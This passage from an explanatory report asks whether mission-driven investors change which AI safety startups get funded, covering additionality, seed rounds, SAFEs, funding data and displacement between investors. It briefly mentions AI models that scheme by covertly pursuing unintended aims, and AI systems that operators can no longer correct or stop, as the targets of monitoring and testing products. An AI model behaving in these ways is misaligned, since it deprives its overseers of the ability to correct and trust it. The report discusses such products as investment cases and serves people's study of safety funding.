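# Does Mission-Driven Investment Change Which AI Safety Startups Exist?

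## What additionality means and how startups are funded

Additionality is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. The term is standard in international development and carbon markets, where funders have long had to ask whether a project they paid for would have gone ahead anyway. The same question applies to buying shares in AI safety startups, for-profit companies whose stated aim is to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Some investors want only a return, while others also want their money to make a difference.

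Suppose an AI safety startup is raising $3 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares, at a valuation of $15 million, including the new money. A mission-driven investor, meaning one who chooses companies partly for their effect on AI safety, offers $500,000 of the $3 million. What changes if the investor says no?

If a mission-driven investor withdrew its $500,000 from a startup's $3 million round, the effect could range from nothing to the failure of the company. Another fund might invest the same amount on the same terms within a week, leaving the company's hiring and product unchanged. If nobody replaced the money, the round might close at $2.5 million. A company spending $150,000 a month would then run out of money in a little under 17 months instead of 20, so the founders would have to persuade their next investors about three months sooner. A less keen investor might supply the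 $500,000 but push the company's valuation, including the new money, from $15 million down to $12 million. The existing owners would then give up 25% of the company instead of 20%. Or the other investors might have been waiting for someone with technical knowledge to commit, and the round would collapse without that commitment.

Investors of this kind include Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance (tools for checking that AI systems behave as they should), and Halcyon Futures. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists Halcyon's focus sectors as AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. These investors' backers need not be philanthropists. DNV, which sells assurance and certification to heavy industry, put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund under its own mandate to invest in AI assurance.

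### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the investor had not invested. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025), in *Additionality*, a policy note on green finance, borrow a test with three questions: was there a change in the intended direction, did the investment cause it, and would it have happened anyway? Their example is a company that issues a green bond to pay for wind turbines. If the company would have built the turbines regardless, the bond adds nothing. They call the part of the change that would have happened anyway "deadweight", and impact is what remains after subtracting it.

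The baseline for that subtraction is what would have happened to the company without the investment. If the investor had declined, the founders would have kept pitching, applied for grants, cut their plans, or taken jobs together at an AI lab. Anyone who compares the company two years after the investment with the company on closing day credits the investor with everything the founders would have achieved without that money.

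Before a deal, the outcomes with and without the investment are both unknown, as Breitenfellner and Gohm concede, and afterwards the counterfactual still can't be observed. FERDI's *What impact funds in Africa really measure* (2026) points out that another investor may well replace a fund that stays out, whereas usually no one else runs a policy that a state declines to run. Brown's (2025) test is whether an investor with no social aims would fund the deal on identical terms. The terms matter because, in the $12 million version of the invented case, a replacement investor turns up but the existing owners still lose an extra 5% of their company.

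A mission label on the money does not show that the investment is additional. Breitenfellner and Gohm cite an analysis of American corporate and municipal green bonds by Lam and Wurgler, who found that only 2% of the proceeds funded projects with novel green features. The rest went to existing debt or ongoing projects. Unlike seed rounds, bonds trade in large public markets, so the 2% figure is not evidence about AI startups, but the same caution about labels applies to them.

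### The investor's difference and the company's difference

Much of the vocabulary comes from Paul Brest and Kelly Born's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2013), which divides impact into three parts. Enterprise impact is the social value of the goods, services or other benefits a company provides. Investment impact is one investor's financial contribution to that value. Nonmonetary impact covers what investors and others contribute besides money, such as technical help, introductions, or pressure on the company to keep to its mission.

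Each part has its own counterfactual. For the company, Brest and Born separate outputs from outcomes, using the example of a firm that makes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets are the output and less malaria is the outcome. The firm may not have caused that outcome, because a vaccination campaign might have reduced malaria, or the firm's nets might only have displaced nets from government providers. For an AI safety startup, the output could be a monitoring tool that AI labs run on their agents, and the outcome could be fewer harmful actions by those agents. But a lab's own engineers might have built much the same monitor that year without the startup.

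Brest and Born's condition for the investor is that the money gives the company more capital, or cheaper capital, than it would otherwise get. They also assume that the company can use the extra capital productively. A startup that can find only four researchers worth hiring gains little from having money for a fifth.

Practitioners tend to use two levels rather than three parts. Bridges Ventures, a British fund manager, was an early adopter. Its published method for choosing investments had four criteria, one of which was whether the target outcomes would occur without the investment (Bridges Ventures, 2014). *Module 10*, a teaching handout on additionality, credits the firm with distinguishing investor-level additionality (how far the investor was integral to the investment's development or performance) from enterprise-level additionality (how far the investment let the company deliver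 more, or better, than it would have without it). As worded there, both levels still compare the company with and without the investment.

Project Frame's *IV. Additionality*, written for investors in climate companies, separates the investor level from the enterprise level more clearly. The investor-level question is what would happen if this investor did not fund the company, and the enterprise-level question is what would happen if the company did not exist. Impact Frontiers' *Module Overview* describes the company's contribution in the same way. Investor additionality is then the change in a company's funding, terms or conduct that one investor causes, including both investment impact and nonmonetary impact. Enterprise additionality is the change in the world that the company causes, beyond what rivals, AI labs or researchers would have done without it.

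The two combine by multiplication, at least roughly:

*difference made = extra work the company does because of the investor × value of that work beyond what others would have done*

Suppose the $500,000 lets the startup do 10% more safety work than it otherwise would, and others would have done 70% of that extra work about as well and about as soon. The investor's difference is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% of what the company's work would be worth if nobody else could do it. If either factor is zero, the investor makes no difference. The first is zero in Brest and Born's example of an environmentally minded investor who joins a clean-technology fund that ordinary investors would have filled, however valuable the technology is. If the second is zero, an investor can save a company from certain bankruptcy and change only which company makes the product, because another would have made it about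 as well and about as soon.

The second factor can also be negative. A safety tool might mainly give a lab the confidence to release a system it should have held back, and in that case an investor does more harm the more their funding helps the startup exist.

The formula is crude because the last $500,000 in a round often buys less useful work than the first, and because some investors make a company's work more valuable without increasing the amount of it. Project Frame gives the example of a board member who steers research money towards the product with the larger climate benefit.

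Investors forget their own contribution more easily than the company's. In *The G8 Task Force Report*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Brest complains that an official report on impact investing covered at length whether companies do good but barely covered whether investors help them do more. Brest compares an investor without additionality to a child playing with a plastic toy dashboard.

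### Rounds, shares and SAFEs

Whether another investor would have invested instead depends partly on how startups sell shares, which they do in rounds. Pre-seed money typically pays the founders while they build a first version of the product. Seed money then pays for a small team and the search for customers, and the Series A pays for growth once there is some evidence of demand. The boundaries between rounds are loose, and prices have been rising. The *Data & Research* page of Carta, whose software keeps startups' share registers, puts the median valuation for the last quarter of 2025 at $24 million for seed rounds and $78.7 million for Series A. The invented startup, valued at $15 million, is below both medians.

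Those figures are post-money valuations, the agreed value of the company including the new cash. An investor's ownership share is the money put in divided by that valuation. At $15 million, $500,000 buys 3.33% and the full $3 million buys 20%, leaving 80% with the founders, staff and any earlier backers. At the median seed valuation, $500,000 would have bought only 2.1%. Later rounds shrink existing shareholders' percentages. If Series A investors buy a fifth of the company, the 3.33% becomes 2.67%. A holding that small rarely brings a board seat, so an investor who hopes to influence the company has to be useful or persuasive.

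In many of the earliest deals, investors don't receive shares right away. The startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced the SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, in 2013. The investor pays now and receives a right to shares, which the company issues when it next raises a round at a fixed share price. The main term to negotiate is the valuation cap, the highest valuation at which the money converts into shares. In an example from Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, founders who want $1 million and are willing to give up 15% of the company set a post-money cap of about $6.7 million. If they raise only $500,000 at that cap, they give up 7.5%. The Series A reduces SAFE holders' percentage along with existing shareholders'; in an example from Y Combinator's *Post-Money Safe User Guide*, a 15% claim falls to 9.09%. According to Walker (2025), in *YC's Post-Money SAFE Changed How Pre-Seed Fundraising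 Works*, the vast majority of pre-seed deals now use the post-money form.

The funding instrument affects what happens when an investor declines. Founders can sign SAFEs one at a time. If the $500,000 were a SAFE with a $15 million cap and the investor declined, the founders would have $500,000 less but could offer the same claim on 3.33% of the company to someone else the following week.

A priced round usually needs a lead investor, who sets the price and terms for everyone. Each of the other investors receives an allocation, the amount the founders let it buy. If investors ask to put more than $3 million into a $3 million round, the round is oversubscribed and the founders decide whom to cut back. If one investor then turns down a $500,000 allocation, another that asked to take part can use it. Without a lead, the round has no price and often doesn't happen. Prime Coalition, an American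 nonprofit that uses philanthropic money to back climate companies, therefore asks whether any other investor is willing to lead each candidate's round, as it explains in *Additionality in theory and practice*.

### Why venture funds turn down sound companies

A startup can have a good product and paying customers but attract no interest from venture capital, mostly because of the returns a fund needs. A $100 million fund might put $4 million into each of 25 companies for a 15% stake, which later rounds might dilute to 10%. If the fund's managers have told their backers to hope for three times their money, they need $300 million back, ignoring fees.

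A company that sells for $50 million, a fine result for its founders, returns $5 million to the fund. If all 25 companies sold for that much, the fund would receive $125 million after perhaps ten years, a poor return for the wait and the risk. A single sale at $2.5 billion returns $250 million. A company with a 5% chance of that sale, and otherwise worthless, therefore has an expected return to the fund of $12.5 million, two and a half times that of a company certain to sell for $50 million, so the managers should and do choose the riskier company.

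Prime Coalition has collected conventional investors' reasons for refusing climate companies, and several follow from this arithmetic: the return looks too low, the wait too long, or the eventual sale too uncertain. An AI safety startup whose only plausible customers are a handful of AI labs could expect to hear the same objections. But the list also includes doubts about the team and wariness of categories in which too many companies have failed, and Prime does not report how often each reason comes up. A refusal from venture capitalists is therefore weak evidence that a company is both worthwhile and unable to find funding, since investors are sometimes right to refuse.

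### AI safety and AI security

Ordinary venture investors have fewer doubts about AI security, the commercial market for protecting companies' AI systems and agents from attack, leakage and misuse. Fiddler, which sells businesses software for monitoring and controlling their AI agents, is a reasonable example, though it is as much a monitoring company as a security one. Mozilla Ventures, which professes a mission, says it backed Fiddler's $30 million Series C alongside large mainstream firms such as Lightspeed Venture Partners and Insight Partners.

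Apollo Research is an AI safety startup in the narrower sense, as it works on detecting deceptive or manipulative behaviour by AI models themselves. It was one of the first three investments of Juniper's second fund, and it has also received grant money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes an award to Apollo for monitors that watch advanced AI agents for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. So if a fund had not invested in such a company, the money could have come from a grant-maker or a rival fund.

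The main commercial difference is who is harmed when an AI agent or model fails. A bank that buys protection for its AI agents is guarding against its own losses, and will pay up to roughly that amount. Much of the benefit of catching a scheming model goes to people who don't buy the product, so sales forecasts don't include it. The two kinds of protection overlap more in technology than in economics. A monitor built to detect an agent pursuing its own goals may also detect one hijacked by an outside attacker, and a startup founded to do the first may find that its customers are paying for the second.

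## How much ordinary venture money reaches AI safety and security

Mainstream investors, who choose companies only for expected financial return, already put a lot of money into AI security. In the third quarter of 2026, AI security startups accounted for more than one in three seed deals in American cybersecurity, and most of them were building ways to secure AI agents. The count comes from DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies, and is reported in Zorz (2026), *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*. In the second quarter, the share was close to 25%, and all but one of the AI security startups were working on agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026).

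Cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly in both quarters, even as seed deals across all sectors reached their highest number in about three years. DataTribe says the dip may be ordinary variation. If DataTribe sorted companies the same way each time, AI security deals grew in number as well as in share, because their share rose from a quarter to over a third while the total fell only slightly. Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, had counted $855 million in more than 150 AI security seed rounds by late July 2026, an average of less than $6 million a round.

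Some larger totals are less useful here because they cover more than AI safety and security. PitchBook (2025) found that "AI-native" companies accounted for 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals in 2025, but that category includes companies that use AI to defend ordinary networks. Security and privacy startups of every kind raised $10.6 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026). Of that, $4.4 billion came in the second quarter, about 30% less than in the first quarter.

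Totals for AI safety are smaller and less reliable. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* lists 54 rounds worth about $1.43 billion between January 2024 and May 2026. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it has an incentive to make the market look active, but its list is the most detailed count of the field. Annual funding rose from $369 million in 2024 to $626 million in 2025, and the first five months of 2026 added $439 million.

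Only nine rounds make up that $439 million. LMArena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raised $150 million each. WitnessAI, which monitors companies' use of AI, raised $58 million. Those three companies raised 81.5% of the money, while the four smallest rounds totaled about $17 million. The list defines safety broadly, since ranking chatbots by which answers people prefer has little to do with serious harm, but it leaves out every round whose size the company kept private.

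### Fewer and larger rounds

Raising money is harder for most founders than the headline totals suggest. Investors put $187.25 billion into American startups from seed to Series E in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than in the same months of 2021. But they made only about 4,700 deals, little more than half the 2021 number. The average deal was about $40 million, more than twice the median Series A. Rounds of $100 million or more took 81% of all venture dollars in the second quarter, and twelve companies raised more than $1 billion each in the third.

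Companies now raise very large rounds early. Fortune (2026), citing Crunchbase figures, reported in January that over 40% of the year's seed and Series A money so far had gone into rounds of at least $100 million. One was a $480 million seed round for Humans&, a new AI lab. Seed funding totals that include such rounds are a poor guide to whether an AI safety startup can raise $3 million.

Carta's records show a similar pattern. In *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year*, Neville (2026) found that Series C and later rounds raised $31.8 billion in the first half of 2026, while seed money fell by nearly half to $3.8 billion. Companies were still recording second-quarter deals when Neville wrote in early July, so the true fall in seed money was probably smaller. The number of seed deals can also rise while seed money falls, and DataTribe's count, which showed a busy seed market,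 covers the following quarter.

AI companies took 49% of pre-seed dollars in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2025, according to Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026). In the second quarter, investors put more dollars into fewer SAFEs and similar contracts, and the average contract reached a record $276,000. A mission-driven investor's $500,000 would be nearly twice that average but less than 3% of the median Series A round of $17.4 million. An investor of this size is therefore more likely to affect whether a round happens when the company is very young. This is only a rough guide, because founders can replace a missing SAFE more easily than a missing lead investor.

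### The step from seed to Series A

For many startups, raising money is harder after the seed round. Zorz reports that across all sectors, the median pre-money valuation (what a company is worth before the new investment) at Series A was nearly 4.6 times the seed median in the third quarter of 2026, up from less than three times at the end of 2024. The gap widened partly because seed valuations dipped. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that handles many venture deals, also found that median seed valuations fell slightly in the second quarter while those for Series A and later rounds rose sharply.

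The ratio measures prices and doesn't directly count how many companies reach a Series A, but investors usually want more evidence before paying a higher price. The hypothetical startup from the previous section sold shares at a valuation of $12 million before the new cash. At 4.6 times that, its Series A investors would value it at about $55 million, and they would want to see why its value had risen so much in under two years.

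Series A investors mostly want to see revenue. A few years ago the rule of thumb was about $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's continuing contracts. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. A startup selling a monitoring tool for $150,000 a year would have needed seven customers under the old rule and now needs twenty. A security product for banks can find twenty buyers, but a startup whose only plausible buyers are six AI labs would have to sign all six at $500,000 a year each before its 20 months of seed money ran out.

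The number of Series A deals has stayed roughly flat since early 2025 while the number of seed-funded companies has grown, so more companies are competing for about the same number of rounds. A safety startup can therefore raise its seed round easily, with more willing investors than it needs, and then find nobody willing to lead its next round 18 months later. A mission-driven investor who was redundant at seed might then be the only source of money.

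Low revenue may only mean that the product benefits people who don't pay for it. It may also mean that the labs tried the product and found it no better than what their own staff had built. An investor needs to talk to those labs before deciding which explanation applies.

### Which safety work mainstream investors fund

Access to venture money depends heavily on who would buy the product. The best-funded work protects companies' own AI systems and includes agent security, guardrails (filters that block forbidden inputs and outputs) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In the table below, the Oak round comes from SecurityWeek's *Oak Emerges From Stealth Mode With $60 Million in Funding* and the others come from Alspach (2026), *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*.

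| Company | What it sells | Round | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straiker | Testing and runtime protection for AI agents | $64 million Series A, June 2026 | Marathon Management Partners, Citi Ventures, Illuminate Financial, Workday Ventures |
| Oak | Control over what staff, machines and AI agents can access | $60 million seed; founded late 2025 | Accel, Greylock Partners, CRV |
| Reco | Preventing data leaks and unauthorised use of agents | $30 million Series B, February 2026 | Zeev Ventures |
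| Aurascape | Controls on the tools that agents use | $50 million, April 2025 | Mayfield Fund |
| Pillar Security | Red-teaming and guardrails | $9 million seed, April 2025 | Shield Capital |

Oak's seed round was twenty times the size of the invented startup's. Neo, another agent-security company, raised an even larger round in July, of $100 million (Gerut, 2026, *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents*). Investors can be just as eager to join smaller rounds. According to a June Fortune headline, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wanted "every available dollar" of a $30 million round for Runlayer, which governs companies' agents. The next section covers what one more investor can change in a round like that.

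Recent acquisitions make these companies attractive to venture funds. In July 2026 the security company Cyera announced a deal to buy Oasis Security at a $1 billion valuation, and two days later Okta said it would buy Permiso. Both buyers wanted security for AI agents. A fund that still held 10% of a company at a $1 billion sale would receive $100 million, enough to repay the entire $100 million fund in the previous section's example. The Software Strategies Blog (2026) counted $3.6 billion raised by ten agent-security startups as of March. Funding was much lower in some niches. By the blog's count, companies securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software, had disclosed only $40 million in total.

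Guardrails and red-teaming seem to be getting harder to fund as standalone businesses. New Market Pitch counted $51 million for standalone guardrail companies in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and no qualifying deal in the first five months of 2026. It found one red-teaming deal in those five months. Larger products increasingly include both functions, so a founder selling only a guardrail may struggle to raise money even though agent security looks well funded.

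Interpretability and evaluation companies have raised large rounds too, but there are few of them. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised a $150 million Series B at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Lightspeed Venture Partners, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and the mission-driven Juniper Ventures. Menlo had led the previous round, a $50 million Series A that the AI lab Anthropic also joined, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

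Goodfire's stated aims include safe and steerable models, but it can also sell to buyers with no interest in AI risk. It reports using interpretability to halve a language model's false statements, and it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biology model. Goodfire's round is weak evidence that an interpretability startup working only on detecting deceptive models could raise money, because such a startup would have a much narrower pitch.

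Irregular tests how advanced models behave under attack and what attackers could do with them. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures (Irregular, 2025). It was already earning millions of dollars a year and working with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI labs will evidently pay for some outside testing, at least where the danger is a security breach. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the work as practical tools and "not about governance or theory".

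Tests for loss of control, in which operators can no longer correct or stop an AI system, have fewer likely buyers. A lab may want these tests and a government may require them, but an ordinary company that rents a model has little reason to pay for them. None of the nine 2026 rounds on New Market Pitch's list went to a company that mainly does this work.

Apollo Research comes closest. It began as a nonprofit project with a startup grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The venture firm 50Y led its seed round, several mission-driven investors joined, and investors offered more than the company wanted to take. Apollo Research (2026) doesn't give the size of the round, so New Market Pitch's rules exclude it.

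Apollo's round does not prove that mainstream money reaches loss-of-control work. Apollo raised the money to build products, starting with monitors for AI coding agents, which many companies could buy. It expects philanthropy to keep paying for part of its governance work and research. It also describes its backers as investors who support its mission, so the round does not show whether investors who don't share that mission would have invested. A single company can sell shares to fund work that has customers and use grants for some of the rest.

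Grants also support safety work at organizations that have no shares to sell. Some of the AI Safety Fund awards that the Frontier Model Forum announced went to universities and nonprofits. Morgan State University, for example, received one to compare people's performance in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. A venture investor could not have replaced that grant, though another grant-maker could have.

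Hardware verification is harder to classify. It would use features of AI chips or data centres to let an outsider confirm what a developer is running, for instance to check compliance with an international agreement. The main buyers would be governments, and demand would depend on rules that mostly don't exist yet. Ordinary investors do fund a related technology, confidential computing, which lets companies run AI on sensitive data without exposing the data. OPAQUE (2026), which sells it, raised $24 million in February in a round led by Walden Catalyst, at a valuation of about $300 million. Some of the technology could also be used for verification, but OPAQUE's customers pay to protect their own data, while a verification company would need someone to pay for checking on others.

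A later section covers how much any of these products lowers the risk of a catastrophe. An investor should assume that a good agent-security team will find other funding, but that a team whose only product is a loss-of-control test is much less likely to. Interpretability and evaluation companies fall in between, and the number and type of their customers are a better guide to their chances of finding other funding than the label on their work.

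### Booms and slumps

Nearly all these figures come from a strong market. By Wilson Sonsini's count, over 95% of companies raising a Series B or later in the second quarter of 2026 sold shares at a higher price than in their previous round, the highest proportion since 2021. AI shares later fell, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. DataTribe's third-quarter figures end in September, before the sell-off.

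Venture investors usually react to share prices with a delay because they have already raised their current funds, and companies often announce a round weeks after agreeing it. In *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026*, Whiting (2026) found AI and cloud security still popular with investors, and the young companies on the list included Rein Security and Asymptote Labs. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed 27 notable American rounds worth $4 billion in the week to 14 November and 23 worth $1.1 billion the following week. One or two huge rounds can explain the difference, so it is far too early to infer a slump in startup funding from these figures.

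The downturn of 2023 is a better guide to what a slump would do. Tunguz (2023) calculated in *The Hardest Round to Raise in 2023* that by March of that year, Series B funding was down 86% from a year earlier. Early-stage funding was at its lowest in five years, but round sizes had held steady, so investors mostly backed fewer companies instead of giving each one less. This matters for additionality because in such a shortage, a startup that loses an investor is more likely to end up with no round than with a slightly smaller one.

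Startups that couldn't raise a full round in 2023 often turned to bridge rounds, which are top-ups funded mostly by existing shareholders. Carta's *The VC funding market is showing signs of improvement* found that these were becoming more common at every stage from seed to Series C, and warned that some companies would eventually run out of current and new investors willing to fund them. A mission-driven investor who already owns shares could be decisive in such a round if it has kept money in reserve.

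Slumps also change which kinds of companies get funded. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared venture-backed startups by how active the market was when they first raised money. Startups that began in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and patent citations. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier and more novel companies, rather than simply lowering their standards. This is partly because abundant capital makes it cheaper to try an unusual idea.

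Their data covers venture-backed startups generally, so applying it to AI safety is partly guesswork. A company that tests for loss of control, with few customers and several more rounds to raise, looks like the kind of experiment investors fund in a boom and drop in a slump. An agent-security company with $3 million in revenue should keep its mainstream investors longer. If so, a downturn would make mission-driven money more valuable, especially for the work that already has the least access to venture capital.

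Suppose a startup has a 90% chance of replacing a $500,000 cheque in a boom but only a 30% chance in a slump. The expected amount of new money is then $50,000 in the boom and $350,000 in the slump, or seven times as much. But the startup will also need a Series A. If its chance of raising one is 50% in the boom and 20% in the slump, the expected new money going to a company that lasts is $25,000 in the boom and $70,000 in the slump. On these invented odds, the slump is still the better time to invest, but by a factor of 2.8 instead of seven.

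## When one investor merely takes another's place

When an investor displaces another who would have taken the same place in a funding round, the startup ends up with the same money. The value of a mission-driven investor's cheque therefore depends heavily on how likely it is that someone else would have invested instead. The 90% and 30% above are guesses, and a better estimate has to start with what founders do when an investor says no.

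Suppose again that the $3 million round comes up $500,000 short. The founders will probably first ask the investors who have already committed to put in more, because they have already vetted the company and can agree in a day or two. Then they will call anyone they turned away or cut back. If the round was oversubscribed, these calls close the gap with little effect on the company. If not, the founders must pitch new investors, which takes weeks and sometimes months.

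The founders might close at $2.5 million instead. The company would have less cash, but they would own more of it. At an unchanged share price, with the company worth $12 million before the new money, they would sell 17.2% instead of 20%. Or they might hold out for the full $3 million. If two founders each spend two extra months pitching, they lose a combined four months of work on the product, and a replacement investor who knows they are short of time can ask for a lower share price. In the worst case, nobody fills the gap, the other investors lose interest, and the round fails.

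The boom and slump figures above came from a simple sum, which ignores delay and price and counts only the money:

*expected additional capital = cheque × chance that nobody replaces it*

If there is an 80% chance that someone replaces all $500,000 and a 20% chance that nobody replaces any of it, the expected additional capital is 0.2 × $500,000, or $100,000. The investor ties up five dollars for each extra dollar the startup can expect. Partial replacement lowers the figure. If the founders could raise half the money elsewhere in half of the cases where nobody replaces all of it, the expected gain would be $75,000. The chance of full replacement matters far more. At 95% the expected gain is $25,000, and at 50% it is $250,000.

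### When the missing cheque would have sunk the round

The $100,000 estimate holds only if the other $2.5 million arrives regardless, and sometimes it doesn't. The missing investor may have been the lead, or the others may have agreed to invest only if the founders raised the full $3 million, because they thought a smaller sum wouldn't last until the Series A. If the round fails whenever nobody replaces the cheque, the startup loses $3 million in those cases, and the expected additional capital is 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000, which is more than the investor put in.

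The $600,000 is probably too high, because founders whose round collapses rarely give up immediately. If they could still raise $1 million from SAFEs, the collapse would cost them $2 million and the expected figure would fall to $400,000. Many rounds also survive when no one replaces the missing investor. If half of the unreplaced cases end in collapse, with no money from SAFEs, and the other half in a $2.5 million round, the figure is 0.1 × $3 million plus 0.1 × $500,000, or $350,000.

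Claims of this kind also can't be added together across investors. Suppose six investors each put $500,000 into a $3 million round, and if any one of them left, the round would have a 20% chance of failing. Each can claim $600,000 of expected additional capital, so their claims total $3.6 million, more than the whole round. Each is right about what would happen if they alone withdrew. A foundation that funds three of the six can't add up their three claims, and has to estimate what would happen if all three withdrew at once.

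An investor with a small allocation should be skeptical that the round depends on its money. Founders' assurances are weak evidence, since they have an incentive to tell every investor that its support is essential. The lead investor has less to gain from flattery and may answer more candidly about whether the round would close at $2.5 million.

### Where the displaced money goes

In the 80% of cases where another investor would have supplied the money, the investment still has an effect, because the displaced investor keeps $500,000 to spend on something else. That investor may take a place in another startup's round and displace a third investor, who then has to look elsewhere too. The chain ends when someone funds a company that would otherwise have been short of money, or leaves the money in the bank.

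The displaced money could end up in another AI safety startup, an unrelated business, or a company working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Suppose a mission-driven investor values each extra dollar at +1 if it goes to safety, 0 if it goes to an unrelated business, and −0.5 if it goes to capabilities. On average the investment displaces $400,000 (80% of $500,000), and the table shows the value of that money added to the $100,000 direct gain. All the percentages are invented.

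| Displaced investor | Money ends in safety | Money ends in neither | Money ends in capabilities | Total value of the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General venture fund | 5% | 55% | 40% | $40,000 |
| Fund that invests only in AI | 5% | 15% | 80% | −$40,000 |
| Another mission-driven fund | 60% | 40% | 0% | $340,000 |

The 40% for a general fund is plausible, since about half of pre-seed money goes to AI companies and few of them work on safety. The −0.5 is much more open to dispute. Someone who thinks extra capabilities money does no harm would replace it with zero, which would make the first two rows $120,000 each. Someone who thinks it does as much harm as safety money does good would put the AI-only fund at −$200,000. So people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about the effect of displacement, even when they agree on who would have invested.

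Displacing another mission-driven fund looks best in the table only because of the 60% figure. If there are more good safety startups than mission-driven funds can support, the displaced fund will find another that needs its money. If there are several such funds and few startups, it will overpay for a weak company or wait, and the 60% could be closer to 10%.

### The Founders Pledge report

Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead put replaceability at the centre of a 2018 report for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. They illustrate it with a bystander who gives CPR to a woman having a heart attack, an example excerpted in the Philosophy of Finance Fellowship's *ESG and Impact Investing* (2021). The bystander has never done CPR before and injures her, but she would otherwise have died, so the bystander has done a great thing. If the bystander had first pushed a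 paramedic out of the way, the woman would still have survived, but with avoidable injuries.

Investors differ in skill, so replacing one with another can affect a startup even when the cash is identical. A mission-driven fund that takes the place of a firm with better customer contacts may leave the startup worse off than if the fund had stayed away. The fund could equally be the more useful investor, and the amount invested is not enough to tell which is true.

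Hillebrandt and Halstead saw little scope for additionality in large public stock markets, where investors who care only about returns can buy whatever others sell. They were more hopeful about venture capital and angel investing. Fewer investors see each of these deals, and those who do have incomplete information, so one person's decision can change the company's cost of capital. But they thought such opportunities were hard to find, and they still regarded displacement as a fundamental risk.

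Hillebrandt and Halstead split the risk into two questions: would an investor with no social aims have made the investment anyway, and would another socially motivated investor have done so? Accepting a lower return makes the first less likely, since ordinary investors won't follow. It may not make the second less likely, because a worthy company with poor returns can attract many socially motivated investors willing to lose a little money on it. Hillebrandt and Halstead therefore recommended looking in areas that are unfashionable among such investors. They accepted that nobody can be sure who would have stepped in, but held that an evaluation should still attempt a probability, because a rough figure such as 80% is better than none.

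Overall, they concluded that donating to effective charities usually does more good than impact investing. They thought investing might be a good option for people who work on a problem other investors neglect, invest at the angel or venture stage, accept some financial sacrifice, and know more than competing investors. Based on one leading platform's evaluation of its own impact, they judged that donations were probably more than ten times as effective. That estimate doesn't apply to AI safety, where the best grant and the best investment may fund quite different work, and a successful investment returns money the investor can use again.

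After Vox wrote about the report, Hillebrandt and Halstead changed how they framed their findings because they thought the article was more critical of impact investing than their arguments warranted. The changes were minor and did not alter the reasoning about displacement.

### Owning good companies and changing what happens

An investor can care about holding shares in good companies or about causing good things to happen, and the difference matters when one investor merely displaces another. Landier, Sastry and Thesmar describe investors who care about causing good things as "impact-seeking". These investors value the consequences of their own decisions, and they care about a company's effects on the world whether or not they own any of it.

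*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models competition between investors to own socially valuable assets. Investors who just pick good companies end up competing with commercial investors for deals that would have happened anyway. Those who count only the change they cause look for companies that commercial investors would leave unfunded. Green and Roth found that some alternatives to the most common social-investing strategies produce both more impact and higher financial returns.

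The higher returns are surprising, since one would expect the neglected companies to be less profitable, but a hypothetical example shows how they can occur. Ordinary investors want an expected return of 20% a year. An agent-security startup offers 20% and would do 10 units of safety work. A startup that tests for loss of control would do 6 units but offers only 17%, so ordinary investors refuse it. Mission-driven investors who like to own the most beneficial companies all want the agent-security startup, and they bid up its share price until the expected return falls to 15%. Their money changes little besides the price, because the startup would have done the 10 units of work without them. An investor who counts only the change it causes buys into the testing company, gets an expected return of 17% rather than 15%, and adds 6 units of safety work.

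The advantage in returns disappears if nobody has bid up the popular company. The agent-security startup then still offers a 20% return, and an investor who backs the testing company instead earns three percentage points less a year. So the result is more a reason to be wary of crowds of mission-driven investors than a reason to expect good returns for any one of them.

Green and Roth also found that a company can sometimes have more impact by raising its profitability than by raising its social value. In the example, if the testing company signed enough customers to lift its expected return from 17% to 20%, ordinary investors would fund it, and the mission-driven money could go to a third company that had no backers. A founder who spends six months finding paying customers instead of improving the tests may therefore be serving the mission well, but only if those customers want roughly the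 same tests.

### Canada's subsidised venture funds

Canada's government tried something similar nationally when it subsidised venture funds to enlarge the total pool of venture capital, and the country may have ended up with less. The subsidised funds, called Labour Sponsored Venture Capital Corporations, raised money from individuals, who received tax breaks on contributions of up to C$5,000. Private venture funds raised theirs from institutions, without tax incentives, as Cumming and MacIntosh explain in *Comparative Venture Capital Governance*.

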